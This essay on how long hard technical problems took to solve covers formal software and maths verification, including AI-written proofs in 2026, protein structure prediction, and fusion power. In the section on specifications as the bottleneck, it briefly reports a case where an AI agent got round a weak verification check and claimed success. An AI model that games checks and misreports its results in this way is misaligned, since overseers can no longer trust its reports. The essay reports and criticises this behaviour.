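Much of the effort on seL4 was a one-off. Heiser expected that a team with the tools and experience from seL4 could verify a similar kernel in six person-years, compared with 22 for seL4 itself. He estimated that building a comparable kernel without any proof would take four to six person-years. The first solution to a problem can therefore take several times as much work as the second, so a record that contains only first solutions will overstate the work a mature method requires.

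Heiser put the project's cost at $6 million, or $800 per verified line. He compared this with $87 million for a high-level security certificate. That figure is exactly $10,000 per line, so it presumably comes from a rule of thumb rather than an actual bill.

Testing had found 16 bugs in the kernel. Verification found about 460 more: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. So about a third of these errors were in the description of what the kernel was supposed to do. The proof helped to expose them because it is hard to prove that a kernel meets a specification that contradicts itself or requires something impossible.

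The 2009 proof assumed that four things were correct:

- the compiler that translated the C code
- the assembly code
- the hardware
- the code that starts the machine.

In 2013 the team removed the first assumption for one processor family by proving that the compiled code matches the C. The third assumption looked weaker after the Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed in 2018 that common processors leak secrets through the timing of their operations. The mathematical model of the hardware did not include timing, so the proofs did not rule out such leaks.

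A verified kernel also needs new proofs when it changes or moves to a different processor. Proofcraft, a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, finished the main proof for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones in 2024. It then proved that programs cannot alter data without permission, in 2025, or read it without permission, in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). These results came 15 to 17 years after the original proof.

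### Verified code in browsers

Cryptographic routines are much better suited to verification than whole kernels because they are short, change little, and can often be specified by a formula. Curve25519, a key-exchange method that Daniel Bernstein published in 2006, mostly requires arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Programmers write that arithmetic in unusual ways to make it fast. A forgotten carry may affect only one input in billions, so random tests will almost certainly miss it.

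In 2014 Yu-Fang Chen and colleagues verified the central step of two fast implementations. In November 2017 Firefox adopted a fully verified implementation from a project by Microsoft and French researchers, and the following year Google added verified arithmetic from MIT to Chrome. Hundreds of millions of people used verified code without noticing, because it did the same job as the old code and ran about as fast.

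A proof of this kind shows only that the code computes the formula. If the undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026 affect elliptic curves, verified implementations are as vulnerable as unverified ones.

### Checking known mathematics by machine

Mathematicians use the same proof assistants to check theorems that have already been proved. The theorem is the specification and the published proof is a guide, but the formal proof must include every step the published one leaves out. These projects allow an unusually clear comparison of the effort required before and after AI.

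The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. In 2003 Hales started a project to produce a machine-checked version, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. It finished in August 2014.

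| Theorem or text | How long the checking project took | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 6 years, 15 people | |
| Kepler conjecture | 11 years, an international team | |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of AI agents | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days, dozens of AI agents and the staff directing them | 43.1 million lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and ten years later the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed a machine-checked version. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to write one, and he holds a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents completed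 a machine-checked proof in 2026, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them a platform his group had built, which kept a map of all the theorems they needed and their dependencies. They used it to choose what to prove next. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. A separate program confirmed that the statement they proved was the one in Mathlib.

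The agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At an assumed price of $50 per million, these would cost $300,000, a little more than one person-year at the $250,000 used earlier. The text the agents read would add to the cost, but the total is still likely to be well below that of several mathematicians working for years.

Expectations went out of date quickly in the case of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof that the list of these groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article for China Science Daily, a team led from Tsinghua University used AI between January and August 2026 to check the odd order theorem, which is part of that proof, and three other theorems. The article, from 3 September, said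 that a complete check of the full proof was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced one.

Axiom's team had to resolve 34 notable differences from the published arguments, along with many misprints and missing conditions. The theorem held, but a proof that mathematicians had relied on for decades contained gaps. In November Axiom also released a machine-checked version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom says the machine-checked version is 16 million lines long.

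Lines of proof are a poor way to compare the productivity of people and AI, because AI-written proofs are often much longer than they need to be. Claude wrote more than a million lines a day, while each person working on the seL4 proof wrote about 16,700 lines a year. Calendar time and cost are fairer measures, and both fell sharply. Buzzard thought the Fermat result taught us nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what machine checking could now achieve. The agents already had a correct proof to follow, which is a large advantage over researchers who don't know whether a solution exists.

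### AI and real software in 2026

The same methods were soon applied to software that people use. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs, produced in collaboration with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

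Anthropic avoided most of the work of writing specifications by starting from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds random data to open-source libraries to see whether they crash. Claude turned each test into a general claim, that the program exits normally on every input up to a certain size, and then tried to prove it. Where the claim was false, trying to prove it exposed a bug. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed. An average program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

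The guarantee is narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it covers 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But crashes and memory errors cause many of the most serious security flaws, including Heartbleed.

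Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of a single system. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the main software library for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. They proved, for example, that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code, so they don't depend on a correct compiler. The project took four weeks, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The project found no new flaws. When the team tried older versions with known flaws, the AI system identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible, which is good evidence that the specification was strict enough to catch real flaws.

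The coverage was again partial. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the team verified a small program built around the library's functions for one-to-one messages, not the whole library.

The closest successor to the seL4 proof is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about the finished binary running on up to eight processor cores, including interrupts, devices and power failures. Of the four things the 2009 seL4 proof assumed correct, the new proof still assumes only the hardware, because it either covers the compiler, assembly code and start-up code or doesn't depend on them. But xv6 is far smaller than Linux, and hardly anyone uses it outside the classroom.

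### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

In the Signal project, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. The checker verifies the proof, but people have to judge whether the specifications and descriptions are correct. A careful reader who manages 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took. Consistent with this, humans guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own.

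Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification services, but independent examples support their argument. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One component passed every proof but worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support. Another passed although it derived keys with some of the data in the wrong order. In a third case, the agent got round a weak check and reported success.

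Some failures happen in code that the proof never covered. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random data to a verified file-compression program and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a system whose developers had announced a plan to verify all its core components. The verification established strong properties, but only for certain parts, and the system still had a bug. Users who hear that software is "verified" may not know which parts the claim covers.

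Some specifications are easier to write because someone has already done most of the work of defining what "correct" means. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. A compression format has a published standard, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation follows it. Crash-freedom needs almost no specification, which is why Anthropic could cover 123 libraries at once. A company that rewrites an old program can use the old version as the specification and require the new one to give the same answers.

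Nobody has written a specification for much other software. A word processor or a tax system has thousands of requirements, many of them unwritten or in conflict, and "do what the user wants" is even harder to define for an AI system. AI can draft specifications, but the drafts may often be wrong. Experts made about 150 mistakes in the specification for seL4, a kernel of 8,700 lines, and discovered them during a long proof that they wrote by hand. When AI agents write the proof, fewer people will work through it and notice oddities in the specification, unless the agents report them.

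Proof is therefore no longer the bottleneck for tasks where it used to take the most work. The other tasks had a different main obstacle, which easier proofs alone will not remove.

### The four dates

| Problem | Stated precisely | Solved in principle | Solved usably | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler for a realistic language | 1967 | 2006 | About 2015 | Not yet |
| Verified general-purpose kernel | 1970s | 2009 | 2014 | Not yet |
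| Verified code for Curve25519 | 2006 | 2014, for the central step | 2017 | 2018 |

We count CompCert as usable from the year AbsInt began selling it, and seL4 from the year it became open source. Either date could arguably be several years earlier, since some industrial users had already tried the software. The starting dates are even less certain. McCarthy and Painter defined what it means to compile sums correctly in 1967, but a mathematical description of C detailed enough for a compiler proof came decades later.

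The verified code for Curve25519 was in wide use a year after a browser first adopted it, while CompCert and seL4 remain specialist products more than a decade after they became usable. Two companies could add the Curve25519 code to their browsers without asking anyone else to change anything. A manufacturer that adopts seL4 has to rebuild much of its software around a different kernel, and one that adopts CompCert has to accept slower code to avoid errors it may never have noticed.

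## Protein structure prediction: 50 years of work and a sudden advance

Researchers can check a predicted protein structure against an experiment because the correct answer exists in nature, whereas a proof about software depends on a specification that somebody had to write.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, such as which other molecules it can bind. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quickly and cheaply. But to find the shape, they often have to grow crystals of the protein and record how the crystals scatter X-rays, which can take years and may fail. The prediction problem is to calculate a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

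### Why it looked possible, and why it was hard

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts up RNA, and it stopped working. When he removed the chemicals, the protein refolded without any help from a cell and worked as before. The protein's amino acid sequence was therefore enough to determine its shape. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, Anfinsen said that predicting a protein's shape was becoming more realistic.

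Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a blind search through a protein's possible shapes was hopeless. If each of 100 amino acids can take just three positions, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A computer that tested ten trillion of them a second would need about 10^27 years. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they cannot be trying shapes at random. Ken Dill and colleagues suggested in *The protein folding problem* (2007) that short stretches of the chain fold first and then come together, so most shapes never arise. This accounts for the speed, but a programmer still has to work out the final shape.

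### A contest with hidden answers

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in real use. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) notes that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", because the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years.

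Experimenters who have just worked out a structure, or are about to, keep it secret and give the organisers only the sequence. Teams usually have three weeks to submit a prediction. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct position. They work out the percentage within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four figures. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a score of 20 is mostly random, 50 means the overall fold is right, 70 means the shape is accurate both overall and locally, and above 95 means the prediction is as good as an experiment.

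| Round | Best results |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random for the hardest proteins |
| 1996 | A little better than random |
| 1998–2002 | Gains mainly for proteins of medium difficulty |
| 2004–2014 | Little overall progress |
| 2016 | About 40 for the hardest proteins |
| 2018 | Above 60 for the hardest |
| 2020 | About 85 for the hardest; AlphaFold 2's median for all targets is 92.4 |
| 2022 | Slightly better for single proteins, much better for complexes |
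| 2024 | Almost no change for single proteins |

Most of the gains up to 2002 came from better ways of finding a related protein whose structure was already known and using it as a template. This works because related proteins keep nearly the same shape long after their sequences have diverged. The hardest proteins are those without such a relative. For these, teams had to rely on physical models of the forces between atoms, which had some success with small proteins but failed with larger ones.

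During the stall, experts were often more optimistic than the scores justified. Dill and colleagues wrote in 2007 that structure prediction had become "quite good". According to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*, a feature in *Science* declared the problem solved, "sort of", in August 2008. Earlier that year, Zhang (2008) had reported that proteins longer than 150 amino acids were still hard to predict without a template, and many human proteins are several times that long.

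### What changed

The new information came from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. Researchers can line up versions of the same protein from thousands of species and look for positions that change together, which are probably in contact.

Since the first CASP, people had tried to predict which amino acids touch by looking for pairs that change together across related proteins. The results were poor because some pairs change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together even though they are far apart. From about 2010, new statistical methods analyzed all the pairs at once and could separate most direct links from indirect ones.

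Neural networks then learned to recognise contacts in these data. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning at CASP to 2012. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) reports that 26.7% of the best team's most confident predictions of long-range contacts were correct in 2014, rising to 74.4% in 2018.

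DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first entered in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold came first, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Other leading teams were using similar networks.

For 2020 DeepMind replaced most of the design. AlphaFold 2 works roughly like this:

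1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up.
2. A network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which represents how the two are placed relative to each other. The network updates the table from the sequences, then uses the table to reweight the information from the sequences, and repeats this many times.
3. A second network converts the table into positions for the atoms.
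4. The program feeds the result back into the first network and refines it.

DeepMind trained the two networks together, so an error in the final structure led to corrections in every step. The first AlphaFold had learned to predict distances, which are only an intermediate step toward the structure. AlQuraishi (2020) explains in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that predicted distances can contradict one another, so no three-dimensional shape fits them all.

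AlphaFold 2 had the best model for 88 of 97 targets. In their overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021), the organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues judged about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's models competitive with experiment.

The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas's group could check using a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have been leaked. The group had X-ray data on the protein but had been unable to turn it into a structure for almost ten years. With AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point, they solved it readily.

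### Counting the effort

DeepMind's team was small. The main AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors. If all of them had worked full time from the project's start in 2016 until 2020, they would have spent 136 person-years. The real figure must be lower, since many joined later or had other work.

The final training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At peak speed, these cores do roughly 200 times as many operations a second as the fastest supercomputer of 2002, although at lower precision. The same run would have taken that supercomputer about six years, so nobody could have built AlphaFold 2 when the stall began, even with the right design.

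The data was by far the largest contribution. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's American managers have put the cost of replacing each structure at about $100,000, which comes to $17 billion in total. Lupas and colleagues write of "many billions of dollars in public investment". At $250,000 per person-year, $17 billion would pay for 68,000 person-years, 500 times the upper estimate for DeepMind's team. However, much of the money went on equipment, and biologists wanted most of the structures for reasons other than prediction.

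The count should also include the people who spent decades working on prediction methods. Ninety-seven groups entered the 2020 round. If 100 groups of three people had worked from 1994 to 2020, they would have put in 7,800 person-years, but the group size is a guess and the early rounds were smaller.

DeepMind's four years are therefore a poor guide to how fast a strong team can solve an old problem without such an archive. Even current AI systems depend on the accumulated data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) reported that general-purpose coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and far worse without them.

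### Could a forecaster have predicted it in 2016?

Extrapolating the nearly flat trend in scores from 2002 to 2016 would have given about 40 for the hardest proteins in 2020, but the actual score was about 85.

The formulas for unsolved problems would not have predicted the solution much better. In 2016, the problem had been open for 44 years, counting from 1972. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance (4/48) of a solution within the next four years, and Davidson's formula with N = 300 gives about 1%. One unlikely outcome doesn't show that either figure was wrong, but neither would have led anyone to prepare for a solution by 2020.

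Contact prediction was a better signal. The best team's precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, while the headline scores had barely begun to move. Someone who followed it could have expected the jump in 2018, but not the one in 2020. The accuracy of the finished structures rose sharply that year, even though the best contact precision, 75.1%, was almost the same as in 2018.

After the 2018 contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops prediction methods, forecast in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the median score would reach 70 to 90 by 2022. He recalled in 2020 that he had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, and that he might have called this impossible without simulating the physics. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reliably getting the overall fold right, a less demanding goal, would take about four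 more years at AlphaFold's pace.

A blogger's simple arithmetic came closer. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, automatic-ally (2018) noted that the score had risen from 40 to about 58 in one round, which left room for only about two more gains of that size. Read as a forecast, this gives scores of 76 in 2020 and 94 in 2022. But the forecast rests on only two data points, and the same arithmetic in 2016 would have predicted almost no progress.

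Many experts were wrong about what solving the problem would require. In 2008 the CASP organisers added a category for refining models with physics because they thought data-based methods could never reach atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concede that this assumption now looks incorrect. Anyone who shared it would have waited for better physical simulations and paid too little attention to neural networks.

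AlQuraishi's mistake led him to distinguish engineering problems, where experts know which pieces they need even if the work is enormous, from scientific problems, where nobody knows the path and finding it may take a year, a decade or a century. Protein structure prediction seems to have been a scientific problem before 2018. A careful observer in 2016 could have raised their estimate of the odds of progress but had no good grounds for naming a date. The 2018 results then gave about two years' warning. People could recognise the warning only because they had a trusted score, which a field such as alignment may lack.

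### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

The protein-folding problem traditionally covers three questions: what physical code links sequence to shape, how proteins can fold so fast, and whether a computer can predict the shape. In *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, Bowman quotes these questions from a review by Dill. AlphaFold 2 answered only the third question, and only for most single proteins. It predicts the final shape but doesn't show how the chain folds into it. Many proteins also switch between several shapes, and most work in complexes with other molecules.

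In 2020 AlQuraishi thought that predicting complexes had become an engineering problem, and possibly predicting a protein's alternative shapes as well. The next round supported him on complexes, where accuracy rose enormously in 2022. Then progress slowed. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, write that things "seem to have stalled" in the 2024 round, known as CASP16. By then teams could also use AlphaFold 3, which handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins. The results varied a great deal:

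- **Single proteins:** No team could improve much on 2022, probably because the remaining differences are mostly experimental error. Across all the targets, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found no fold that every team had missed.
- **Complexes:** The leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.
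- **Antibodies:** Predictions were poor for three of the eight complexes of an antibody, or a smaller relative of one, with its target. The two partners have no long shared evolution, so there is little co-variation to use.
- **RNA:** Deep learning did no better than older methods, and both failed without a template.
- **Drug-like molecules:** AlphaFold 3 placed about half of them within roughly 1 ångström of the true position, which is about what a chemist needs.
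- **Moving proteins and RNA:** Ten targets had several distinct shapes. For only one did a team predict a previously unknown shape with high accuracy.

Teams also had to rank drug-like molecules by how strongly they bind. The correlation with the true ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.42, meaning about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Giving the teams the experimental structures did not improve the ranking, so knowing the structure is evidently not enough to predict how strongly a drug will bind.

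The organisers suspect that a lack of training data explains much of this. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If the organisers are right, progress now depends partly on slow and expensive experiments. A British project, OpenBind, aims to produce 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules in five years, nearly three times as many structures as were available to train AlphaFold 2.

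CASP's 2026 round, the *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), focused on areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. The organisers generally looked for targets that AlphaFold 3 could not already model well. The first results came out at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs in parallel and selected the best of the resulting models. The ranking only compares teams with one another, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

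### From prediction to use

In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. In May 2026 an open atlas made with another program, ESMFold2, greatly extended the set of predicted structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

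AlphaFold's benefits for drug discovery are real but limited so far. In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine reported using an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that binds to a protein linked to liver cancer. The work took 30 days from the choice of protein, and the chemists made only seven compounds. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues found that predicted structures of two receptors were about as useful as experimental ones in a search for new binding molecules.

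Both results concern the first steps of drug development, which usually takes more than ten years. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, mostly because they do not work well enough or are not safe, and knowing a protein's shape does little to predict either. If finding the structure used to take one year of a twelve-year project, removing that step would save about 8% of the time. The Oxford protein informatics blog Blopig made a similar point in 2020, calling structure only one factor in the productivity of drug research. No drug that began with an AlphaFold structure appears to have reached the market yet, but five years would be very fast for a new drug.

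### The four dates

| Problem | Stated precisely | Solved in principle | Solved usably | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a single protein from its sequence | 1972 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |

A solution in principle took 48 years, from 1972 to 2020, or 26 years if the problem only became precise when CASP began to measure success in 1994. The end date could also be 2018, since Kryshtafovych and colleagues regard the correct folds predicted that year as a solution, for most targets, to the problem "as classically defined".

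Wide use followed within about two years, compared with 16 years for homomorphic encryption. Biologists could look up a structure for free without changing anything else about their work. They could also tell how far to trust it, because AlphaFold 2 estimates its own accuracy for each part of the chain. If the original purpose was a new medicine, the last two dates are not yet known.

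## Fusion power: steady progress without a usable solution

Fusion researchers, like the organisers of CASP, have a measure of progress that most of their field accepts. By that measure, the best machines improved about 30,000-fold between 1969 and 1991, but no fusion machine has ever supplied electricity to a grid.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. The easiest reaction to produce on Earth combines two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires a temperature of about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, and it must not touch the reactor walls.

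There are two main ways to confine fusion fuel. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine invented in the Soviet Union, uses magnetic fields to hold a very thin plasma for seconds or longer. A laser facility crushes a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before the rest flies apart.

### Lawson's conditions

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful fusion reactor would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

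The first requirement concerns temperature. A hot plasma radiates energy, and without outside heating it stays hot only if fusion replaces the energy it loses. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts. The neutron escapes with 14.1 million, and the helium nucleus keeps the other 3.5 million, which heats the fuel. Both this heating and the radiation grow with the square of the density, so density doesn't affect which is larger. Heating exceeds radiation above about 50 million degrees, or 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the unit physicists use for plasma temperature.

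The second step concerns density and time. Heating a cubic metre of fuel to temperature T takes an energy of 3nT, where n is the number of nuclei in it. If the fuel stays hot for a time τ, it releases n² × R × E × τ / 4, where E is the energy per reaction and R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. Leaving out radiation, the energy released divided by the energy put in is

n × τ × R × E / (12T)

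Doubling the density and halving the time therefore gives the same result. Between about 10 and 20 keV, R grows roughly with the square of T, so the ratio grows in proportion to n × T × τ. This product of density, temperature and confinement time is called the triple product. In a tokamak, the confinement time measures how quickly the plasma loses its heat.

### Three meanings of success

The gain, Q, is energy output divided by energy input, and much confusion about fusion comes from what people count as input. Scientific gain counts only the energy delivered to the plasma or the laser target. A scientific gain of 1 is called breakeven, but a power plant at breakeven would still consume far more electricity than it produced.

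Suppose a tokamak's heaters deliver half the electricity they use to the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. For each unit of heating, the plant uses 2 units of electricity and gets back 0.4 × (Q + 1). At Q = 1 it recovers only 0.8 units. It covers its own needs at Q = 4, and at Q = 20 it produces 8.4 units and uses about a quarter of them to run itself. Lasers waste more energy. If a laser is 10% efficient, the plant covers its needs at Q = 24 and needs about Q = 100 before its own use falls to a quarter of its output. Wurzel and Hsu also say that practical fusion power will probably need a Q of 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

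A fusion plant that produces surplus electricity could still be too expensive, or break down too often, for anyone to buy. Wurzel and Hsu consider economics and social acceptance as important as energy gain. They note that most private companies have chosen designs with weaker results so far because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier to deploy.

### Fast growth, then a long pause

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, updated their compilation of published results. These are some of the leading tokamaks, with the projections for two that are not yet running:

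| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| TFR, France | 1974 | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Alcator A, US | 1978 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Alcator C, US | 1984 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 6.1 × 10^20 |
| TFTR, US | 1995 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| SPARC, US | 2027, projected | 6.2 × 10^21 |
| ITER, France | 2039, projected | 7.4 × 10^21 |

From 1969 to 1991 the record doubled about every 18 months. Someone who extended that trend in 1991 would have expected ITER's projected value by about 1997, 42 years before the date now planned. But growth almost stopped, and no tokamak in the compilation has beaten TFTR's 1995 result.

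Progress has been slow mainly because the machines are so large. A larger plasma holds its heat longer, so each generation of tokamaks was bigger, cost more and took longer to build. JET's designers started work in 1973 and produced their first plasma ten years later. The next large step was ITER, which the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed in 1985 and which is still under construction.

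The triple product is also a less reliable measure of progress near the goal. TFTR set its record with a plasma at 43 keV, well above the best temperature for fusion, and its scientific gain was only 0.16. JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu explain that higher density can make up for shorter confinement time, but neither can be traded for temperature.

### JET and the National Ignition Facility

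In its 1997 experiment, JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating, which is still the highest gain of any tokamak. Its later experiments released more energy because they lasted longer, producing 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 megajoules in October 2023, shortly before JET closed. The 69 megajoules equal 19 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a day. The gains in these later experiments were lower, at 0.33 and 0.37, but JET's team was preparing methods for ITER rather than trying to break the record for gain.

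Laser fusion passed breakeven first, after a much worse start. In a discussion published in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recalled that physicist John Nuckolls predicted in the 1960s that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough; it took two million. Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) opened in 2009 with a plan to reach breakeven by 2012, but its gain in 2013 was still 0.01.

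The gain then jumped from 0.09 in February 2021 to 0.69 that August, because the helium nuclei had begun to heat the surrounding fuel enough to make it burn faster. *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (Laser Focus World, 2022) reported that 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy on 5 December 2022. By April 2025 the record was 8.6 megajoules, a gain of just over 4.

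The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The 2022 shot released fusion energy equal to about 1% of that, and the 2025 record about 3%, before any loss in turning heat into electricity. NIF's builders wanted it mainly for nuclear weapons research and did not design it to be efficient. Newer lasers could waste much less energy, but a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, and NIF fires at most a few times a day.

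NIF has trouble keeping up even this pace. In February 2026 its director reported that debris had damaged the optics and that his staff had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). He blamed late funding for the repairs. An upgrade due in 2032 should produce more than 30 megajoules from 2.6 megajoules of light, a gain of about 12. A laser power plant probably needs roughly eight times that gain.

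### Was fusion late because governments did not pay for it?

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Similar predictions followed, and *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026) describes fusion as "forever mocked" for being 30 years away. Supporters often reply that the forecasts depended on money that never came.

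Their main exhibit is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. It set out five levels of effort and the year in which each would lead to a demonstration power plant:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Funding held roughly level | Never |

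The faster options would have cost several billion dollars a year at today's prices. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by 2000, at a cost of about $20 billion over 20 years, but it did not provide the money. The yearly budget for magnetic fusion peaked at about $470 million in 1984 and had fallen to about $240 million by 1996. Even 20 years of funding at the peak level would have totaled $9.4 billion. After inflation, spending fell below the level at which the planners had expected never to build a plant. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine at Livermore and mothballed it without running an experiment.

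The United States never tested the 1976 plan, so its dates can't count as ordinary failed forecasts. But this doesn't show that full funding would have produced a power plant by 1990, or by 2005. The machines that governments did pay for are better evidence. TFTR started up in 1982 to reach breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and reached breakeven ten years late. In both cases the plasma behaved worse than the designers had calculated, and a larger budget would mainly have let them find this out sooner.

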